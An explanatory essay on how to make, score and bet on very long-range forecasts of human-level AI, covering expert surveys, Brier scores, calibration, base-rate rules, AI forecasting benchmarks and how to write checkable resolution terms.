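# Forecasting machine intelligence 150 years ahead: how to make, score and bet on very long-range predictions

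## Forecasts of machine intelligence a century or more ahead

Human-level machine intelligence, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do what people can do. Researchers disagree about what would count as AGI and when to expect it, with forecasts ranging from a few years to several centuries away. For his book *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), the writer Martin Ford interviewed 23 people, most of them prominent AI researchers, and asked each for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing. Eighteen named a year and five declined.

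Only two of the 18 participants let Ford print their names beside their guesses, which were the earliest and the latest. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor then working at Google, said 2029. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot and once ran MIT's AI laboratory, said 2200, then 182 years away. Four of the 18 guesses fell between 2029 and 2040, seven between 2068 and 2098, and seven in 2118 or later, including two at exactly 150 years. The mean was 2099. Ford called the survey "very informal" and noted that estimates in most other surveys, which had more participants, clustered between 2040 and 2050.

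Brooks told Ford that 2200 was "just a guess". The following year, in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, he wished he had said 2300, the year he was by then using in talks. That change would move the group's mean only to about 2105, but shifting by a century in a year suggests he was not very confident in the date. Robin Hanson, who writes about the economics of machine intelligence, also gave a long-range forecast in IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017). He expected computers as capable as the brain within a century or so if engineers manage to emulate brains in software, and in two to four centuries if they don't.

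A forecast's horizon is the time between making it and the date when someone can check it. Forecasts with a horizon of ten years or more count here as long-range. Brooks's guess has a horizon of 182 years, longer than any human life, so neither Brooks nor anyone who heard it in 2018 will learn how it turned out.

### What the date means

A median date is the year by which a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of happening. Brooks's median of 2200 means that he thought human-level AI was as likely to arrive by then as to arrive later or never, so neither its arrival in 2060 nor its absence in 2250 would prove him wrong. A median date also does not show how widely the other possible dates are spread. In a 2023 survey listed by AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasts, 1,714 researchers put the 50% date at 2047 and the 90% date at 2186. Ford's 2099 is an average of 18 median dates,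 not one person's median.

To check any of these dates, a later judge has to decide whether the event has happened. That decision is the forecast's resolution, and the written terms for it (what counts, by when, and who decides) are its resolution criteria. Ford set none. IEEE Spectrum asked about "computers as capable as the brain", and three people who answered in the same year interpreted the phrase differently. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a Swiss-based AI researcher, answered in terms of raw computing power and said "soon". Gary Marcus, a psychologist, pointed out that computers already beat brains at arithmetic and memory, then gave 20 to 50 years for reading and reasoning as fluently as people. Brooks rewrote the question to require machines recognisably as conscious as humans, and answered "well over 100 years". Wording also affects survey answers. Grace et al. (2018), in *Viewpoint*, asked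 researchers when each of two events would have a 50% chance of having happened. Their combined answers were 45 years for AI that outperforms humans in all tasks and 120 years for the automation of all human jobs.

In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, Brooks complained that if people can redefine words on a whim, "there is really not much value to your words". His example was Elon Musk's promise of a million self-driving Teslas. Brooks predicted that there would be zero Tesla taxis on December 31, 2020, and defined a taxi as a car that has no safety driver, runs on regular streets among human drivers, and takes a paying member of the public to a destination they choose. He had operationalised the claim, which means turning a loose claim into one that somebody can check by stated steps. He never did this for his own guess of 2200.

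Even a carefully worded question can become unanswerable within months if its source doesn't publish the data, and a question due in 2200 is exposed to that risk for far longer. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used AI agents to write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025. An expert forecaster checked 100 by hand and concluded that three had no valid answer, each time because the permitted source had not published the data. In one case a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. On Metaculus, a leading forecasting website where people write the questions, about 8% are annulled.

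Some of the terms used in 2018 to forecast machine intelligence have become hard to apply in less than a decade. Brooks told Ford that nothing anyone had built was nearly as good as an insect, and in Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence*, he expected machines to be only as smart as a mouse by 2029. In August 2026 Anthropic, an AI company, reported that its model Claude had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, but had produced a new related result. Three months later the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the hypothesis in 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reported that independent mathematicians verified every step. Claude is obviously smarter than a mouse at mathematics,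 but the obstacles Brooks had described to Ford were dexterity and a memory of living in the world from one day to the next, and he gave no test for either.

### Scoring a probability

If a judge does manage to rule yes or no, the usual grade for the forecast is its Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a study of forecasting tournaments, uses this form, though some tournaments double it. Lower scores are better, so a forecaster who says 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall Brier score is the average over many questions.

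The squaring has a purpose, which shows up when the true chance really is 70%:

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Average score when the true chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Forecasters get the best average score by reporting the probability they believe. Overstating their confidence improves the score when the event happens, but worsens it by more when the event doesn't. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) gives the general rule. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where lower is better. The first term, 0.21 in the table, comes from chance and remains even for a perfect forecaster. The second is the penalty for being wrong about the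 probability.

The score in the table's top row is awkward for median dates, because anyone who says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. A judge grading Brooks's answer to Ford in 2200 will give him 0.25, and a judge grading Kurzweil at the end of 2029 will give him the same, although their dates are 171 years apart. To separate them, a judge has to grade both at the same date, and Brooks would need to have stated a probability for 2029. If he had said 2%, he would score 0.0004 to Kurzweil's 0.25 if human-level AI does not exist by then, and 0.96 if it does. But everyone who said 2% would get the same good score of 0.0004, whether they expected human-level AI in 2090, in 2200 or never.

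A single outcome can't show whether 70% was a good forecast, because 70% is compatible with the event happening or not happening. A series of forecasts can be checked for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For a well-calibrated forecaster, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. Checking this takes a good many forecasts, because if ten independent events each have a true probability of 70%, exactly seven will happen only about 27% of the time.

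A forecaster can also be well calibrated without knowing anything about the questions. About 30% of yes/no questions on Metaculus resolve yes, so a person who answered 30% to all of them would be well calibrated and would score about 0.21. A simple rival method like this is called a baseline, or the "forecaster to beat" in MacKay's *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025). The baseline's score depends on the questions. In a town where it rains one day in ten, saying 10% every morning scores 0.09, and in a town where it rains every other day, saying 50% scores 0.25. A weather forecaster who scores 0.15 is therefore doing worse than the baseline in the dry town and better than it in the wet one. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from different sets of events. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* avoids part of this difficulty by comparing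 each forecast with the crowd's median on the same question. Historical frequency can't serve as a baseline for human-level AI because there are no earlier occurrences to count.

### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose each event in a series has a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% and scores 0.25 every time. A rival says 60% and scores 0.16 on the events that happen and 0.36 on those that don't, for a slightly worse average of 0.26. Although the rival is ten percentage points off on every event, on any single event the rival has an even chance of scoring better than the perfect forecaster.

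In this example, skill gives the better forecaster an average lead of 0.01 per question, while luck typically moves the gap by 0.10 on a single question. Averaging over more questions reduces the effect of luck only in proportion to the square root of their number. After 100 questions, luck typically moves the average gap by 0.01, as much as skill does, and MacKay calculates that the rival still comes out ahead 16% of the time. After 400 questions, the rival's chance of being ahead falls to about 2%.

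Other studies with different assumptions give numbers of the same order. In *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a simulation by a Metaculus employee, a forecaster who missed the true probabilities by 6.5 points on average beat a perfect one in about 24% of 50-question tournaments. *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) took a real 64-match contest and assumed that the winner's probabilities were exactly right. The winner would still have needed about 576 matches for a 95% chance of finishing first, and the person in third place about 1,024.

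A single first place in a forecasting tournament is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, especially when the field is large. Aldous simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged from zero to 30 points. The most accurate contestants never won, and the most likely winner was around the 100th best. The top few gave nearly identical answers and so got nearly identical scores, while among the many contestants behind them, someone's errors usually happened to move their answers toward the actual outcomes. The effect weakens when even the best contestants make sizeable errors. Aldous also warns that the model treats people's errors as independent, when in reality people read the same evidence and tend to make the same mistakes.

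All this makes forecasts at Brooks's range hard to score. Someone could write 400 forecasts for the year 2200 today, but one war or one breakthrough would change the answers to dozens of them at once, and correlated questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. The score would also arrive too late for anyone now alive to use it in choosing whom to believe.

### Bets and implied probability

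A bet, unlike a forecast, needs two people who disagree, a stake from each, and a way to decide who won. When Brooks predicted zero Tesla taxis, the investor Kai-Fu Lee replied that if a million of them were on the road in 2020, he would eat them, and he invited Brooks to eat half. Brooks accepted, but the exchange was a joke, and it wasn't a bet because the two men agreed.

When two people bet against each other, their stakes imply a probability. Suppose Ann bets $100 that an event will happen and Bob bets $300 that it won't, with the winner taking all. If the event has a 25% chance, Ann breaks even on average, because she gains $300 one time in four and loses $100 three times in four. This 25% is the bet's implied probability, at which the odds are fair to both sides. It equals the stake on the event happening divided by the total of both stakes, here 100/400, so an even-money bet implies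 50%.

Odds also show how much more a few percentage points matter near certainty. Going from 50% to 55% changes the odds from 1:1 to 11:9, while going from 94.5% to 99.5% changes them from about 17:1 to 199:1. Overestimating the probability by these five points adds 0.0025 to the expected Brier score in either case. But a gambler who bets at 199:1 when the fair odds are about 17:1 is risking $199 to win $1, and will soon go broke.

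Where many people bet, the probabilities implied by the odds can be a hard baseline to beat. MacKay won a 2010 World Cup forecasting contest in the mathematics department at York by 0.002, a margin he attributes to luck. The runner-up, his head of department, had simply submitted probabilities calculated from bookmakers' odds.

A private bet between two people reveals much less about what either believes. Ann's side of the bet is attractive to anyone who thinks the chance is above 25%, so she may think it is 30% or 95%, and Bob may think it is 20% or zero. Kurzweil both forecast 2029 and bet on it against the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* includes Kurzweil's date but has no entry for Kapor, whose published reasons for betting leave it unclear whether he thinks human-level AI will ever arrive.

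## How to arrive at a date or a probability

Brooks called his date a guess, and nearly every published date for human-level AI involves some guessing. In a 2016 review for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, Luke Muehlhauser complained that forecasters almost never explain their reasoning in enough detail for readers to find the step they disagree with. He was 70% confident that human-level AI was between 10 and 120 years away, and he called even that range unstable.

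A forecaster can improve on one person's hunch by surveying experts, letting experts respond to each other's answers, extending a trend, estimating how far the field has come, or counting the years of failure so far.

### Expert surveys

The longest-running survey series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the October 2023 round, which collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, for example 10% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. The survey team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50%.

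That year was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It was 2116 for "full automation of labour", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. These answers are hard to reconcile. If a machine can do all of a surgeon's tasks, it can do a surgeon's job, so the date for occupations should be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier. Different groups answered the two questions (1,714 people for tasks and 774 for occupations), so no individual respondent contradicted themselves.

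The same gap appears in the earlier rounds, including the 2016 round that *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes:

| Survey round | Respondents | 50% date, all tasks | 50% date, all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

AI Impacts reported a fourth round, from 2024, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

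Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest some explanations. Only the people asked to date the automation of tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking through hard cases may have made full automation seem further off. Some may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although they were told to consider only feasibility.

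The write-in answers are evidence against another possible explanation, that "occupations" made people think of physical work and "tasks" didn't. Respondents most often named computer and mathematical work as the last category to be automated, with 91 mentions, followed by the sciences with 77.

Changing the form of the question also changes the forecast date, even when the event stays the same. Half the respondents supplied years for fixed probabilities, and the other half supplied probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For the all-tasks milestone, forecasts reached 50% at 17 years in the first group and 34 years in the second. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally to get the published date of 2047.

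Small changes in the threshold can also move the date a lot. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences when machines would be able to do a given share of the work that humans are paid for. The median 50% date was 25 years away for 90% of tasks and 50 years away for 99%. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) used a lower threshold, "most human professions" at the level of a typical human. Their survey was done several years before most of these surveys and got a median of 2040 to 2050.

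The largest wording effect on record is in estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), people the institute asked gave a median of 5% when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with some example probabilities as a guide, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

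Surveys have further problems at a range of 150 years. If the last year offered to a respondent is 50 years away, any estimate for a later year depends on the shape of the curve fitted to their answers. For half the 2023 sample, this includes the estimate for 2116. A few extreme answers can also shift the mean by decades. When Müller and Bostrom asked the most-cited living AI scientists for the year by which they were 90% sure of high-level machine intelligence, the median answer was 2070 and the mean was 2168.

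The results aren't stable either. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for occupations moved 48 years closer, after a year that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of people who had also answered in 2016. Their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

Critics often suspect that enthusiasts are more likely than sceptics to answer these surveys. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies that the invitations didn't mention AI risk and that 15% of the people contacted in 2023 took part, which is ordinary for a survey of this size. Researchers who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than others and were less likely to respond, so correcting for that would move the date earlier. *Artificial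 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to become AI researchers, a bias that inviting the whole field can't remove. Grace says the results "should be treated as rough estimates".

Muehlhauser suspects that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive may say 10 to 50 years, because less than 10 seems too soon without a clear path and more than 50 seems overconfident. If he is right, survey medians would fall in that range regardless of when the technology will actually arrive.

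### The Delphi method

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, puts the same questions to a panel several times. After each round, the organisers share the spread of answers and the reasons for them, without names, and panel members can revise their own answers. Anonymity is supposed to stop a famous or forceful person from swaying the others. The result is usually a median, with a narrower spread of answers than in the first round. Researchers still use the method. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts judged which AI risks matter most, but they gave no dates for human-level AI.

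In 2016, Muehlhauser proposed a Delphi exercise on AI dates, with a panel that would mix people who had thought about the question for years with AI scientists who had given very different answers. Feedback may help, because individual dates in the 2023 survey varied enormously, yet only 10% of those asked thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher.

But Muehlhauser also noticed that when he persuaded someone to change their mind about part of the argument, their overall date rarely moved. Delphi depends on people exchanging reasons. If those reasons don't determine the dates, the outliers may just learn in the later rounds where the middle is. The organisers of a 150-year forecast will never find out whether the panel converged on the truth or only on each other, as they soon would with a one-year forecast.

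### Extending a trend

The classic way to get a date without polling anyone is to estimate how much computation the human brain performs, then extend the trend in the price of computing to the date when a machine that powerful becomes affordable. The roboticist Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil popularized this approach. In 2009 Moravec expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain in 20 to 30 years.

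Nobody knows how much computation the brain does. Moravec's best-known figure is about 10¹⁴ operations per second and Kurzweil's is about 10¹⁶. This hundredfold difference shifts the forecast date relatively little because the price of computing falls exponentially. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, puts the recent fall at around 30% a year. At that rate, a hundredfold drop takes about 13 years, so using Kurzweil's figure instead of Moravec's delays the date by about 13 years. A millionfold error would shift it by about 39 years.

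The bigger weakness is that the method only gives a date for the hardware. By one version of Moravec's method, computing power equal to a human brain already cost about $3 an hour in 2015, but human-level AI didn't exist. Most of the AI scientists Muehlhauser spoke to thought software would be the bottleneck, and he could find no principled way to add a delay for it. He was also unimpressed that the hardware dates agreed with the surveys, since Moravec's and Kurzweil's numbers were well known and may have influenced the experts' answers.

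This method can hardly produce a date 150 years away. If the price of computing kept falling by 30% a year for that long, it would end up more than 10²³ times lower, and enough computing power to match any plausible estimate of the brain's would have become affordable long before then. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2176 must think either that the trend will stop or that something other than computing power is limiting AI, and the price curve doesn't help to judge either claim. Price trends can also reverse. Wiblin reports that the cost of renting an H100, an AI chip from 2022, rose by 50% in the first half of 2026 because demand exceeded supply.

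### Hanson's question

Hanson tries to measure progress toward human-level ability directly. He asks researchers who have spent 20 years in one area of AI how much of the distance to that goal their area has covered in that time. When he asked informally in the years up to 2012, the typical answer was 5 to 10%, and most researchers had seen no acceleration. At a constant rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, which matches the range he gave IEEE Spectrum.

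The question is attractive because people can answer it from what they watched happen in a field they know. But they still have to judge how far away the goal is, and the arithmetic assumes a constant speed. Suppose an area covered 5% of the distance in the last 20 years. At that pace, the remaining 95% would take another 380 years. If progress instead doubles in each 20-year period, the area covers 10%, then 20%, then 40%, and reaches the goal in about 66 years.

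Some evidence suggests that AI has sped up since Hanson's interviews. Most respondents to the 2023 survey said that their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it than in the first. However, half of them had worked in their area for five years or less, so few could have answered Hanson's question. Wiblin cites an index of about 40 AI benchmarks that has risen two to three times faster since September 2024 than in the two years before. Repeating Hanson's interviews now might therefore give much earlier dates, at least in areas such as programming. But a machine can't do everything people can do until AI reaches human level in the slowest area, and the date for that may still be closer to his old estimates.

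### Base rates

A forecaster can also estimate a probability just from how long people have been trying. Under one simple rule, an event that hasn't happened in T years of trying has a t/(T + t) chance of happening in the next t years.

The rule follows from assuming only that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the wait between the first attempt and the success. The T years already past are therefore equally likely to be any fraction of that wait, from 0 to 1. The event arrives within the next t years if and only if that fraction is at least T/(T + t), which has probability 1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t).

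AI researchers usually date their field from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so in 2026 T is 70. The chance of human-level AI in the next 150 years comes out at 150/220, or 68%. An older formula, Laplace's rule of succession, adds 1 to the denominator and also gives 68%. But other starting dates are defensible:

| Start of the count | T in 2026 | Chance by 2036 | Chance by 2176 | 50% date |
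|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843, Ada Lovelace's notes on Babbage's computing engine | 183 | 5% | 45% | 2209 |
| 1956, Dartmouth workshop | 70 | 13% | 68% | 2096 |
| 2012, breakthrough of deep learning in image recognition | 14 | 42% | 91% | 2040 |

The 50% date is always as far in the future as the starting date is in the past. Under this rule, disagreements about when AI will arrive are mostly disagreements about when people seriously began to try.

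The rule also assumes that the hazard rate falls over time, because a long failure suggests a hard problem. The hazard rate is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it hasn't happened before. With T = 70, the rate for the coming year is 1/71, or 1.4%, and after another 150 years of failure it would be below 0.5%. If the rate instead stayed at 1.4%, the chance of the event happening within 150 years would be 88%.

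Counting effort instead of years changes the answer even more. If the amount of AI research has doubled every 20 years since 1956 and keeps doing so, nearly all the research that will be done by 2176 is still to come, and the same formula gives more than 99%.

The definition of the event matters too. The rule takes no account of difficulty, so with a start in 1956 it gives 68% for machines that can do every task, for machines that can do every occupation, and for the recognisably conscious machines that Brooks had in mind. If researchers had not begun trying to build a machine that is both human-level and conscious until 2012, the rule would give 91% for that machine. But a machine that is both can't be more likely than a human-level machine of any kind, for which the rule gives 68%. With a loose enough definition, the event has already happened.

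The rule also doesn't account for news. In late 2025 the Riemann hypothesis had gone 166 years without a proof, so the rule would have given a 0.6% chance of a proof in the next year. Alpöge and Claude then proved it. Anyone who knew how quickly AI was improving at mathematics had a reason to choose a higher probability, although one surprise doesn't refute a 0.6% forecast. The rule works best as a starting point that forecasters adjust for whatever else they know.

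### Where forecasters stood in 2025 and 2026

According to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), between January 2022 and June 2025 the median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system moved from 2055 to 2033.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a more cautious picture. In April and May 2026 the institute polled a panel of AI experts along with superforecasters, who have proven unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments, mostly over short horizons. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected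 it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

The 2050 date is the median only for the 80% of cases in which AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. That chance doesn't reach 50% until roughly 2057. The other 20% of cases include those in which human-level AI is 150 years away.

The earliest dates come from people who study the automation of AI research. In November 2026 METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) by forecasting that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed AI development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before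 2028.

They mostly extrapolate trends over a year or two. They extended recent trends in research skill, in self-reported productivity and in the share of Anthropic's tasks that AI performs, and got dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up as large as the one they inferred from METR's report had a probability of under 4% even in their most aggressive model. Early in 2026, the middle 80% of dates for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195 in the same group's model with the assumptions of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the field's best-known short-timeline forecasters. That left a 10% chance of a wait of more than 168 years.

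Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also points out that people who discuss "timelines" often mean different events, such as the automation of AI research or the point after which human decisions no longer matter. A forecast of an automated AI researcher in 2027 and a forecast that most of an expert panel will recognise an AGI in 2050 could therefore both be correct.

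The case for a longer wait rests mainly on the gap between tidy tasks and messy ones. Wiblin, who shortened his own timelines by about a year in the first half of 2026, gives four reasons why they could still turn out long:

- Nobody knows how wide a range of skills an AI needs before it can improve itself without human help.
- Current models may lack something essential, such as learning from few examples or having original insights.
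- Training on problems with checkable answers, such as code, may not make models much better at open-ended work.
- Automated research may run short of computing power for its experiments.

His best illustration is a café in Stockholm that an AI system has managed almost entirely by itself. It hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it sometimes forgot to order food, and after two months $16,000 of the $18,000 it started with was gone. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November makes his point about original insights look weaker, but not his point about open-ended work, because a proof is about as easy to check as any work can be.

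University researchers tend to be more sceptical than people at AI companies that AI research will lead to explosive growth. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports this difference among 25 leading researchers interviewed in August and September 2025.

Still, a "long" timeline is much shorter than it used to be. For Wiblin it means the mid-2030s. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, was known for expecting a wait of several decades, but in a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026 he gave a median of 2040 for full automation. The accuracy of recent forecasts doesn't show who is right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey about AI progress during 2025, in which people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

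### AI systems as forecasters

A forecaster can now also ask an AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests language models on 500 yes/no questions every two weeks. Half concern data series such as interest rates, and half come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. In autumn 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were ahead, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The leading models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and the institute projected a tie in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In mid-2026 it announced that several models were "statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters".

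Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but its main objection is sound. The human score comes from a single exercise in July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise as news comes in. The models have improved since then, but the human score has not been updated. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so the institute could compare them only indirectly, through other models.

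Good Judgment also complains that models copy market forecasts. One version of the test gives them the current market forecast, and GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with it. Copying a good market is a sensible way to score well, but it won't help with forecasts for 2176, for which no such market exists.

Direct contests suggest that the best AI systems and the best people are now close in forecasting skill. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that an AI system finished third, behind two humans, in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup. The contest had only about 50 questions, so luck could easily have decided the order.

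All this concerns questions that resolve within months. Astral Codex Ten also tried a longer one, the chance that the rate of colds in the United States will halve by 2040. Two AI systems gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. The 7% forecast took five minutes and cost $8. The agreement is only somewhat reassuring, because the three forecasts may not be independent. The two systems also gave a US–China treaty to slow down AI a 1% and a 2.2% chance. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog and hopes for such a treaty, decided that they were probably not good at this kind of question.

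There are good reasons to doubt that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasts. A forecaster can do well over a few months by knowing the current state of things and how often it changes, but the current state is a poor guide to the next 150 years. ForecastBench even supplies the current value for its data questions. Skill may not carry over between subjects either. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, who have done well in geopolitics, were among the groups that most underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress. ForecastBench can't soon show whether skill carries over to longer ranges, because its first forecasts date from 2024 and it can't score a ten-year forecast before 2034.

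## How to write terms that a later judge can apply

A forecaster who has settled on a date or a probability still needs wording that a stranger can apply decades later. One forecast from 1972 was that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. It reached about 370, so the forecast was wrong. Another, from 1964, was that automation would advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and nobody can say whether that was right. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, but it could only play chess.

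*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) discusses both examples. Muehlhauser looked for old forecasts whose accuracy he could check, and found it hard to learn much from them, partly because of their wording. Even the carbon dioxide forecast is incomplete, since its author named no measuring station and didn't specify a yearly average or a seasonal peak. But none of the usual choices would make up a difference of 10 parts per million. As Muehlhauser notes, loose wording does no harm if every reasonable reading gives the same answer. A forecaster can't count on that, because nobody knows in advance how close the result will be.

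### Four faults

Vague terms leave a judge unsure what to look for. Another forecast from 1964 was that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000. Muehlhauser couldn't tell whether this meant a universal vaccine, a single vaccine against several diseases, or wide delivery of several vaccines.

A word that is clear today can also become vague before the deadline. When Alan Turing wrote about computers in 1936, he meant people who calculate. By 1950 he was distinguishing "digital computers" from "human computers", as *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) points out. The meaning of "intelligence" is even less stable. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how people raise the standard for intelligence whenever AI meets it.

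When a prediction has no threshold, the judge knows what to measure but not how much is enough. "Reliable" weather forecasts were supposed to be in use by some date between 1972 and 1988, but the forecaster didn't specify how accurate they had to be. A central data store with "wide access" was supposed to exist by some date between 1971 and 1991. If the internet counts as the store, the decade in which this prediction came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

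Most of the old forecasts also came without a stated confidence. Someone who gives each forecast a 50% chance and sees half of them come true is perfectly calibrated, with an average Brier score of 0.25. With the same results, someone who gave each forecast 90% would be badly overconfident and score 0.41. Forecasters who did express confidence usually used words like "possibly" or "likely", which people interpret as very different probabilities.

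Finally, the data may not exist when the date arrives. A forecaster in 1967 expected the United States to have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. Even this simple figure was hard to check, because the researchers Muehlhauser commissioned found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the sources had figures only for other years.

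A careful writer can fix the terms, the threshold and the probability on the day of writing, but the data needed to judge the forecast depends on what other people do until the end date.

One remedy Muehlhauser mentions is to write down the loose forecast and have a human judge rule on it later. He thinks this could work for almost any forecast but would often be too expensive. To avoid the expense, forecasters usually look for an official statistic that can stand in for the event.

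### An official statistic

In August 2026 five people bet on whether AI would soon make the US economy grow explosively. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it would, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho, which implies a 20% probability (60/300) of explosive growth. They worked out the terms on X within about two days and wrote them up as *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026).

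The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per capita is at least 15% above its previous peak. In a normal year, GDP per capita grows by about 2%. The terms use the 15% figure and the 2033 deadline in place of the word "explosive", which doesn't specify a threshold.

The bettors named one data series, real GDP per capita in Table 7.1 of the national accounts, which the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes every quarter. They gave the series code and specified the price index that BEA uses to remove inflation, so a judge won't have to choose between two sources, as happened with the 1967 population forecast. BEA currently expresses the series in 2017 dollars and will probably change the base year before 2033, but this should hardly affect the result because the terms depend on a ratio.

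The bettors compare each quarter's GDP per capita with its previous peak, which is the highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. The usual measure of growth, a comparison with the same quarter a year earlier, is misleading after a recession. If GDP per capita falls from 100 to 85 and is back at 100 a year later, it has grown by almost 18% in a year, although people are on average no richer than before the recession. Growth from the previous peak is zero. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in the second quarter of 2021, when US GDP was about 12% higher than a year earlier, mostly because the economy was recovering from Covid.

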